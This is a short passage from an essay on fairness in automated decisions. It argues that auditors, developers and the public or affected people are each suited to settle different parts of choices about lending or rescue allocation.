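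Different people are also qualified to settle different parts of the choice. Auditors can re-examine a sample of old cases to determine whether past assessors mislabelled applicants. The developer can measure how much each tolerance reduces accuracy. People who answer to the public and people who live with the decisions should decide whether a group is owed an equal share of loans or rescues even when the records are correct.
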